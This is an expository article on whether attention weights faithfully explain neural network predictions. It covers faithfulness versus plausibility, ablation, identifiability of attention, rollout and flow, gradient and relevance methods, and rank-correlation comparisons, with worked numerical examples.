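# Whether Attention Weights Faithfully Explain Model Decisions

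## Attention weights and what a faithful explanation requires

Attention is a calculation inside a neural network that mixes information from different parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence. The network computes a weight for each part. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. Software can shade each word by its weight to make a heat map. Many people, including researchers, read such a map as showing why the network made its decision, but a sizeable literature has disputed that reading since 2019.

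*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives a typical example, a film review whose writer recalls wondering, fifteen minutes in, whether to leave the theatre or sleep, and later writes "what a waste of time". A network that sorts reviews into negative (0) and positive (1) gives this one a score of 0.01, and the word "waste" stands out in the attention heat map. The map alone can't establish that the network called the review negative because of "waste", although readers will probably infer this and may be right. The reason lies in what the attention weight on "waste" multiplies.

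### One attention layer on a recurrent network

The network here is recurrent. It processes the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) in order, and at each token it computes a new vector, called the hidden state, from the current token and the previous hidden state. Jain and Wallace mainly used a bidirectional version, which makes one pass in each direction and joins the two vectors at each position. The hidden state at "waste" therefore also carries information about the words before and after it.

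Attention then turns the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ into a single vector:

1. It gives each hidden state a score, $e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$. Training sets the numbers in $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The vector $q$ is the query, against which the calculation matches each state. In question answering the query is the encoded question. A classifier with only one text has no such second input, so $q$ is either a learned constant or drops out.
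2. It converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, $\alpha_t = \exp(e_t) / \sum_k \exp(e_k)$, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.
3. It computes the weighted sum $c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

An output layer multiplies $c$ by learned numbers $\theta$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result to a prediction between 0 and 1: $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$.

Here is the whole calculation for the three tokens "what a waste", with invented hidden states of two numbers each and invented scores.

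| Token | Hidden state | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| a | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| waste | (−3, 0) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |

The exponentials add up to about 23.8, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the hidden states is (−2.65, 0.27). If $\theta$ is (1, 1), the output layer adds the two numbers to get −2.38, and $\sigma(-2.38)$ is about 0.085, which is a confident "negative" prediction. A heat map of this example would shade "waste" dark and leave the other two words almost white.

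This form of attention comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) described each hidden state as containing information about the whole input sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position. They wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a hidden state. They also plotted the weights and read them as showing which positions in the source sentence mattered for each translated word. The plots are persuasive. In one, the French "zone" lines up with the English "Area", although the two languages order the phrase differently. But most of the later problems start with treating the weight on a hidden state as the importance of the word at that position, when the hidden state also contains information about other words.

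### Heads and layers in a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part altogether. In their design, the transformer, every position in the text has a vector, and learned matrices turn that vector into three others. The query of a position goes into the matching, the key is what other positions' queries match against, and the value vector is what the position contributes to the mixture. Position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

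$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

and the result for position $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it. The recurrent classifier above follows the same pattern, except that it has one query for the whole text and each hidden state serves as both key and value.

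One such calculation, with its own matrices, is called an attention head. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues runs eight heads in parallel, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Residual connections add the input of each of these two parts to its output, so a position's old vector is combined with the output of attention rather than replaced by it. Together these steps make up one layer, and the encoder has six layers. The vector at a position after each layer is the transformer's version of a hidden state.

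The recurrent classifier has one list of weights, but this encoder has 48 heads, and each computes a 20 by 20 table for a sentence of 20 tokens, for a total of 19,200 weights. To draw a heat map over the 20 words, one must pick a layer, a head and a row, or average over some of them, and nothing in the calculation determines the choice. Vaswani and colleagues nevertheless named more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of the design, and reported that many heads behave in ways related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

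### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether a heat map explains a decision depends on what counts as a successful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that earlier work often blurred. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They admit that "reasoning process" has no settled meaning for a neural network. For attention weights, a narrower definition is enough, under which an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the output depended on.

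An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. A developer can train a second network on human-written explanations to produce a fluent paragraph for each of the first network's decisions, but nothing ties that paragraph to how the first network works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasons. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

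They also hold that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. In the film review, highlighting "waste" is convincing because a human critic would point to it too, but that agreement is evidence about human readers. The network may have based its score on "15 minutes", or on several dull words together, and the heat map would look just as sensible.

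Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though every heat map would be unfaithful. Attention weights seem to have an advantage over such a system because they are part of the model's computation, but Jacovi and Goldberg hold that this claim needs checking like any other. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

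### Causal importance and ablation

What an output depended on is a causal matter, and the direct way to find out is to change something and run the model again. The causal importance of a token, a head or an activation is the amount by which the output changes when one removes or replaces it. The removal itself is an ablation. For a token $t$ in a text $x$ the simplest measure is

$$I(t) = f(x) - f(x_{-t})$$

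where $f$ is the model's score for the predicted class and $x_{-t}$ is the text without the token. Scoring every token in a text of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs.

Researchers remove a token's influence at different points in the model, and the choice of point matters. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) replaces one input token at a time with an unknown-word marker. Another option is to leave the text unchanged, set a token's attention weight to zero and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes a third, which zeroes the token's value vector but keeps its query and key, so the attention weights don't change.

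The three-token example shows how far two of these can differ. Setting the weight on "waste" to zero and rescaling the other two to 0.731 and 0.269 raises the output from 0.085 to 0.73, which flips the verdict to positive. Doing the same to "what" or "a" moves the output by less than 0.03. If the word "waste" is deleted from the text instead, the encoder runs again and the remaining hidden states may change too. If the −1 in the state for "what" was there only because "waste" came later in the sentence, that state becomes (0, 2), and the output is 0.85 even if the scores stay the same. In that case, part of the influence of "waste" had reached the output through the state for "what" and appeared in the heat map as part of the weight on "what".

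Ablation also has weaknesses. Deleting a word produces text unlike the texts the model trained on, so the output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the word was important. Bastings and Filippova (2020) raise this problem for erasure tests in general in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Words can also be redundant. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", deleting either one may change nothing while deleting both reverses the verdict. A single list of word scores, whether from attention or ablation, leaves out such combinations.

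Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, as summarised by Bastings and Filippova, raise a more philosophical objection. They argue that a causal explanation requires changing one variable while holding the others fixed, and that nobody can change attention this way in a deep network. The objection has some force for transformers, where changing one layer's attention weights also changes the queries and keys of every layer above. It has much less force against deleting a word and recording the new output, which is a well-defined experiment.

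### Three claims about the weights

People who argue over heat maps are often arguing about different claims. The most modest claim is that the weights show where information is mixed. Within a single head, this is arithmetic. In the example, the hidden state at "waste" was multiplied by 0.844 and added to the sum. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find it sensible to treat attention in this sense as a partial form of transparency. But the weights describe only the mixing that attention does, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* found that other components of a transformer layer also play an essential part.

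A stronger claim is that the weights rank the input words by influence. Most readers take a heat map to show this, but the claim holds only if the hidden state at each position represents the word at that position and a larger weight means a larger effect on the output. The arithmetic guarantees neither. As Bastings and Filippova note, attention weights reflect a single stage of the computation, whereas an importance score for a word should cover the whole path from input to output.

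Whether the ranking holds for a particular model has to be tested, and some developers now do this. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a network for predicting irregular time series, zeroes the weights of either the three most attended variables or the three least attended, rescales the remaining weights and compares the prediction errors. Removing the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper takes its results together as evidence that the weights are faithful. The test is reasonable, but this result is weak support, because zeroing weights that were already tiny barely changes a weighted sum unless the vectors behind them are very large. The test also removes a variable from only one attention branch at a time, which is a milder change than removing it from the input.

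The strongest claim is that the weights give the only correct account of the decision, and the 2019 dispute was largely about this claim. Jain and Wallace found very different weights that led to nearly the same output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

Showing that attention weights are not unique does not show that their ranking of the words is wrong. Suppose the hidden states at "what", "a" and "waste" were all (−2, 0), because the encoder had spread the negative sentiment across the phrase. Every possible set of weights would then give the same output, about 0.12, but deleting "waste" from the text might still change all three states and reverse the decision. The exercise refutes the claim that the model predicted "negative" because the weight fell on "waste", but it leaves open whether the word itself caused the prediction.

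Recent surveys differ in how much they conclude from this evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention weights, which follows directly from the evidence. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that raw attention is unreliable as a faithful causal explanation. That may well be right, but showing it for the influence of words requires ablation evidence.

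### Why results from recurrent classifiers do not simply carry over

Most of the early experiments used a recurrent classifier with a single attention layer just before the output. Jain and Wallace restricted their main conclusions to recurrent encoders, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only recurrent models with attention on top, apart from simpler networks used as a diagnostic. Three years later, in *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) still found only a few studies of attention as explanation in models with many heads, and called for work on how the single-head and multi-head cases differ.

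A model that classifies single texts may hardly need attention. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent models with all attention weights fixed at equal values. Accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell by only 0.8 points, from 90.7%. On SNLI, a dataset where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by 41.8 points, from 75.7%. Translation quality also dropped sharply. Vashishth and colleagues argue that with only one text, the weights work as a gate that turns each state up or down, and that findings about such weights are weak evidence about tasks where the model depends on attention.

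Their contrast is real, but much of the drop on SNLI comes from the model's design. Its classifier receives a weighted sum over the first sentence only, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second sentence, and the remaining 33.9% accuracy is about what guessing among three labels would give. The experiment shows that this model needed attention on SNLI, but not that the weights ranked the words correctly.

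The other difficulty is depth. The recurrent classifier sends the weighted sum straight to the output layer, while a transformer passes it to the next layer, where more attention heads mix it again. From the second layer on, every value vector contains information from several tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that tokens mix heavily, although the original token at a position remains largely recoverable, less so in later layers.

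Abnar and Zuidema measured what this does to the ranking of words. They trained a small transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared the attention weights, averaged over heads, with the effect of blanking out each token. The average rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third, and had recovered only to 0.29 by the sixth. Correlations varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations from 0.27 to 0.52, and this is one small model on one grammatical task, so the exact figures should not be expected elsewhere. Still, within this network, attention weights went from a fair guide to word importance in the first layer to no guide by the third, a change that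 an experiment on a classifier with one attention layer cannot detect.

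## What the weights leave out of the calculation

In the small transformer that Abnar and Zuidema trained, attention weights no longer reflected word importance by the third layer. Mixing between layers is one reason. But even before any mixing, a weight can misrepresent a word's importance within a single head, because the head multiplies the weight by a vector that the heat map doesn't show.

### The vector behind each weight

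Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$. The function $f$ computes the value vector and then applies the head's part of the output matrix. Position $j$ therefore adds a vector of length $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, the weight times the length (or norm) of the transformed vector. Suppose a head puts weight 0.9 on a token whose vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 on a token whose vector has length 3. The contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.30. The second token adds more than three times as much as the first, yet a heat map would leave it almost white.

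Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much this matters in BERT, a widely used transformer encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. It mattered moderately for most tokens. The vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's mean, and for ordinary words they had almost no correlation with the weights (−0.06). The separator tokens that mark the end of each passage received very large weights, but a larger weight tended to come with a shorter vector (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled. Clark and colleagues had earlier guessed that heads put weight on the separator when there is nothing useful to collect, and the short vectors fit that guess. Later work calls such tokens attention sinks.

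BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), but the attention weights had almost no correlation with rank (0.06), so a heat map of the weights doesn't show this effect.

The same correction helped in a German-to-English translation model. Picking the source word with the largest weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8 in the best layer, and picking the one with the largest weighted length gave 25.0. This gain is modest, since the standard deviations over five training runs were 3.7 and 1.5. The average over all layers also improved, from 68.5 to 60.4. The test measures agreement with reference alignments, which could in principle be high even if the model barely relies on the weights or lengths used to produce the alignments.

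Even the length of a weighted vector doesn't measure a word's influence on the score, because length ignores direction. In the film-review example, the hidden state for "what" was (−1, 2) and its weight was 0.114, so the weighted vector has length 0.26. The output layer adds the vector's two components, which partly cancel, so "what" moves the score by only 0.11.

### Different weights that give the same output

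Different attention weights can also produce the same output when one value vector is an average of others. Suppose the third of three value vectors is the mean of the first two. Weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then both give $0.5v_1 + 0.5v_2$. The third token's weight can take any value from 0 to 1 without changing this result, as long as the other two split the rest equally. Everything after this head therefore computes the same thing in each case, even though the heat maps can look very different.

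*On Identifiability in Transformers* shows when this must happen. Stack the vectors $f(x_j)$ as the rows of a matrix $T$, one row for each of $n$ tokens. A row of weights $a$ produces the output $aT$, and a changed row $a + b$ produces the same output whenever $bT = 0$. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Every row of $T$ passes through a value vector of only $d_v$ numbers, so at most $d_v$ rows can be linearly independent. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, at least $n - d_v$ independent directions $b$ satisfy $bT = 0$.
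2. The new weights must still add up to 1, so the entries of $b$ must add up to 0. That is one more equation, and it leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ directions.
3. No weight may become negative. Softmax weights are all strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

A text longer than $d_v + 1$ tokens therefore has infinitely many sets of weights with the same output, and the weights are, in the paper's term, not identifiable. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, which leaves at least 63 free directions for a text of 128 tokens and 447 for one of 512. The proof guarantees none for a sentence of 20 tokens. It also doesn't establish how much the alternatives differ from the original weights. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are close to zero and can't be lowered much without becoming negative, so the alternatives may all be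 close to the original even though there are infinitely many.

The paper's remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that $T$ cancels. In the example above, both sets of weights become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In BERT, raw and effective attention are the same for texts of up to 64 tokens and correlate less as texts get longer. The large peak on the separator in the middle layers disappears in effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring lengths.

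Effective attention is unique, but largely by convention. It is the row of numbers with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give the head's output, and nothing in the model makes one third each a better choice than the weights the head computed. Its entries can also be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, try to repair this with a projection that keeps the sum at 1, which they call efficient attention. They also claim to prove that its entries are never negative, but a small example contradicts this. Take three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, with weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The projection turns these weights into roughly 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

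The result is still unique given the head's output, and Naim and Asher take this to restore the explanatory power of attention. But a prediction usually depends on less than the whole output of a head, so weights that are unique given the output may not be unique given the decision. In the film-review example, the output layer gives the states for "what" and "a" the same score, 1. Their weights add up to 0.156, and dividing that total between them differently changes the weighted sum but leaves the prediction at 0.085.

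### Whether queries and keys could produce the alternatives

A trained model computes exactly one set of weights for a given input, so any alternative set is hypothetical and would require a head with other queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how a head generates its weights. The head multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix to get an $n$ by $n$ table of scores for $n$ tokens. If each key has $d_k$ numbers, the rank of that table can't exceed $d_k$. The head can produce an alternative set of weights only if a score table of rank at most $d_k$ yields it.

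To test this, they trained a one-layer classifier on IMDB film reviews. They then took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative weight tables for each by taking random steps along the free directions. Every alternative weight table needed a score table with a rank above 64, the maximum the head allowed.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because low-rank tables are so rare that random steps would almost never land on one, however many exist. It is more informative to compare the number of free numbers with the number of equations they must satisfy. With 128 tokens, a score table of rank 64 has 64 × (128 + 128 − 64) = 12,288 free numbers, while reproducing the head's output at every position takes 128 × 64 = 8,192 equations. This surplus suggests that many alternatives exist, but doesn't prove it. With keys of 32 numbers, there are only 7,168 free numbers, which is fewer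 than the equations. This fits with what Bhardwaj and colleagues argue, that shorter keys make the weights more nearly unique. They also conclude that the weights of a standard transformer remain prone to non-uniqueness.

Shorter keys did not reduce accuracy in the experiments. Accuracy on IMDB was 88.6% with keys of 4 numbers and 80.3% with keys of 64. But unique weights aren't necessarily faithful. In the example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are unique as long as the two vectors point in different directions, yet they still rank the tokens wrongly.

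### Tracing attention back to the input words

*On Identifiability in Transformers* also measures how much BERT mixes information from different tokens across its layers. It uses gradients, which show how strongly a small change in each input token would change a hidden vector. After the first layer, the token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of its own vector's total sensitivity. The share was 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. It was usually still the largest share, but in the last two layers another token had a larger one at 30% of positions. By this measure, a large attention weight on the seventh position in layer 12 is mostly a weight on words other than the seventh.

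Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input words. Both average the attention weights across the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W$, then account for the residual connection by averaging $W$ with the identity matrix, which gives $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$. One of them, attention rollout, then multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first.

Take two tokens and two layers, with

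$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the residual term and multiplying gives

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.55 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top layer's weights alone suggest that position 1 depends more on token 1 (0.6) than on token 2 (0.4). Rollout reverses the order, giving token 1 0.45 and token 2 0.55, because the first layer had already mixed much of token 2 into position 1.

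Attention flow treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the most that could flow from a top position to each input token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest link. From position 1 to token 1, the two paths carry min(0.8, 0.55) = 0.55 and min(0.2, 0.05) = 0.05, for a total of 0.60. To token 2 they carry 0.45 and 0.20, for a total of 0.65. With more layers the paths share links, so finding the total requires a maximum-flow algorithm instead of a simple sum. The calculation also finds each token's maximum separately. The 0.60 and the 0.65 can't both flow at once, because only 1.0 leaves position 1.

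On Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, rollout and flow both did much better than raw weights in the upper layers. By the sixth layer, the rank correlation with the effect of blanking out tokens was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, against 0.29 for raw attention. Flow had reached 0.70 by the third layer, where rollout stood at 0.51. But in the first layer, where the residual term is the only change, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.32, so the fixed half-and-half mixture can make the scores worse. The gain was also slight for DistilBERT, a smaller, pretrained version of BERT, on film-review sentiment. Over 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

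Both methods take only the weights as input, so they have the same problems as the weights of a single head. A separator token with a large weight counts in full even if its vector is very short. Neither method includes the feed-forward networks or the normalisation steps, and averaging the heads hides any difference between them. Their scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. The scores are also the same whichever answer one wants explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for rollout. That paper still uses rollout, but makes the more modest claim that rollout closely records how the network routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) similarly treats the result as propagation under the rollout approximation, not as the actual course of the hidden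 states.

How much the omitted parts matter depends on the architecture. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, Zhang and von Delft (2025) built a classifier for simulated physics data with no feed-forward network or normalisation between its two attention blocks. It performed almost as well as a version with both. In such a network, multiplying the attention matrices comes much closer to the real calculation than it does in ordinary language models, which include both parts, but the value matrices still transform what passes through.

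In language models that generate text, each position can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both rollout and flow towards the start of the text unless one corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by manipulating attention, found that flow needed too much computation to run on large language models and tried an adapted form of rollout. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method. These scores measure agreement with annotated answers, so they bear on plausibility at least as much as on faithfulness.

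### Attention, gradients and deletion in one model

Until 2024, the dispute over attention weights rested mainly on experiments. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) instead takes a network simple enough to solve by hand and derives what different explanation methods return for it. The network has one multi-head attention layer followed directly by a linear output layer. Each value vector contains only one token and its position, with no mixing between tokens, so if attention weights explain decisions in any network, they should do so in this one.

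For one head, the calculation is short. Let $w$ be the output weights and $s_t = w \cdot v_t$ the score that token $t$ would give by itself. The network's score is the weighted average $f = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. Holding the query $q$ fixed, the gradient with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$ (the vector that represents the token at the input) is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top w + \frac{s_t - f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_k^\top q \right]$$

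where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the value and key matrices. Removing the token and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

$$f - f_{-t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(s_t - f)$$

The attention weight appears in both formulas, which helps explain why heat maps often look about right. The weight contains no information about the other factors, which depend on the value vector and the output layer. Deleting a token with a weight of 0.9 has no effect if its score equals the average.

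These formulas also apply to the film-review example if one leaves the hidden states as they are:

| Token | Weight | Length of weighted vector | Weight × token's own score | Change in score from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.114 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| a | 0.042 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| waste | 0.844 | 2.53 | −2.53 | −3.38 |

"Waste" ranks first in every column, but only the last two columns show that it pushed the prediction towards "negative" while the other words pushed it the other way.

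Lopardo and colleagues give an example in which the methods also rank the words differently. They explained one prediction of a sentiment model with attention, several versions of the gradient, and LIME, which removes random sets of words many times and then fits a linear model to the results. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input marked it as negative. Attention ranked "popular" highest, whether they averaged over heads or took the maximum, and no other method did.

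They conclude that the other methods capture more useful insights than attention weights do. The formulas support this conclusion about how words influenced a prediction, but they don't show that gradients or LIME are faithful. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word, which Bastings and Filippova distinguish from how much the word contributed. A model can be very sensitive to changes in a word that contributed little.

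### Adding gradients and relevance to attention

The weights leave out the value vectors and the output layer. One can try to include them by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. In the one-head model, this gradient is $s_t$, the token's own score. The products, shown in the fourth column of the table, add up to the score of −2.38. So in this simple case, gradient-weighted attention divides the output exactly into signed contributions from the tokens.

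Deeper networks need a rule for carrying such contributions through every layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in every layer add up to the output score. Chefer and colleagues (2021) combined this kind of relevance with attention gradients and multiplied the layers together as in rollout. Unlike plain rollout, their method gives a result that depends on the class being explained. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) builds on their method but singles out the relevance that passes through heads it identifies as important, so its maps also depend on that selection. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads in a rollout for image models.

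Early relevance methods for transformers applied their special rules inside the attention blocks but skipped the feed-forward networks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) follows its efficient form, in which the relevance of an input is the input times a modified gradient:

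$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

Here $z$ is the output being explained, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the tilde marks the changed rules for the backward pass. One such pass scores every token, so the method needs much less compute than ablation.

The drawback is that the result depends on the rules for dividing the score. Requiring the parts to add up to the right total is a weak constraint, since a score of −2.38 can be divided among three words in infinitely many ways. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing rules left out the contribution of token positions. Even an exact division doesn't measure the effect of deleting a word. In the table, "what" contributes 0.11 to the score, but removing it changes the score by 0.44, because its weight passes to the other words and most of it goes to "waste". *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines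 this disagreement between relevance scores and the effect of removing one token at a time.

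## Comparing attention with other measures of importance

In the best-known test of attention weights, Jain and Wallace compared them with other measures of word importance. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other sensible measures do. They chose two such measures, gradients and leave-one-out, and computed both for the test texts of 12 tasks.

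### Gradients, deletion and Kendall's rank correlation

The gradient measures how fast the output changes in response to a tiny change in a word's input. Jain and Wallace took its absolute value, so a word counts as important whether it raises or lowers the prediction. They also held the attention weights fixed, which leaves out any influence a word has by changing those weights. They thought this suited a heat map, which shows the weights as the model computed them.

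The leave-one-out importance of word $t$ is how much deleting it changes the model's output, measured as the size of $f(x) - f(x_{-t})$. With two classes, this is the absolute change in the probability of either class. Unlike this version of the gradient, leave-one-out importance includes the effect of any resulting change in the attention weights.

To compare two lists of scores, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both lists put the same word higher. If they agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then for $n$ words without ties

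$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here is an invented example for the phrase "a truly dull film".

| Word | Attention weight | Gradient importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| truly | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| dull | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| film | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The four words form six pairs. In both lists, "dull" ranks above the other three words and "truly" ranks above "a", so four pairs are in the same order. The order differs for "film" and "truly", and for "film" and "a". τ is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The share of pairs in the same order is always (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here and would be about half for unrelated lists.

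### Weak correlations in recurrent models

The 12 tasks included sentiment, news topics, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge summaries, question answering and SNLI. For each task, Jain and Wallace trained a bidirectional recurrent network with attention on top. For contrast, they trained an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately, so each hidden state contains information about only one word. The table gives average correlations with the attention weights for six of the tasks, split by predicted class for tasks with two classes.

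| Task | Average length (tokens) | Recurrent, gradients | Recurrent, leave-one-out | Averaging, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes, discharge summaries | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
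| bAbI 2, questions needing two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| CNN, questions on news articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Across all 12 tasks, the average τ for recurrent models ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37, as on IMDB, means the two rankings order about 69% of word pairs the same way.

Document length affects whether such a correlation is statistically significant but indicates little about its strength. Chance alone would often produce a τ of 0.3 between unrelated rankings in a text of 19 words, but almost never in one of 761. To be significant at the usual 5% level, τ must reach about 0.33 in the short text and 0.05 in the long one. This is why the correlation was significant for 99% of the CNN articles, where it averaged only 0.20, but for under 60% of the SST sentences, where it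 averaged about 0.4.

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weak correlations, because each of its hidden states can contain information about every word. The gradients fit this explanation. With the attention weights fixed, and leaving out a factor that is the same for every word, the gradient importance of word $t$ is

$$g_t = \Big| \sum_s \alpha_s \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t} \Big|$$

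where $x_t$ is the input for that word. In a recurrent network the sum runs over all positions, so the weight $\alpha_t$ is only one of many that matter. In the averaging encoder only the term for position $t$ remains, and $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression. The high correlations there are therefore partly built in, and they aren't independent evidence that the weights are faithful. The averaging encoder was also markedly worse at question answering, so the 0.84 on bAbI 2 describes a poor model.

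### The replication on clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the comparison on five medical predictions, including readmission within 30 days, death within a year and complications after knee surgery. The notes averaged roughly 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. Correlations between attention and gradients averaged 0.24 to 0.49 for the recurrent model and 0.55 to 0.89 for the averaging one, and all were statistically significant. The pattern matches that of the earlier study, although two of the three researchers also worked on that study and used most of the same method.

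In a new experiment, they trained a logistic regression on the words in the notes, ignoring word order, and computed substitute attention weights from the size of each word's coefficient. Putting these weights into the trained recurrent model lowered its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive patient above a random negative one) from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.83 to 0.80 for mortality, but raised it from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee surgery. Without any attention layer, the recurrent model's AUCs were only 0.63, 0.74 and 0.66. So the model needed some way to pick out words from a long note, but a quite different choice of words often worked nearly as well.

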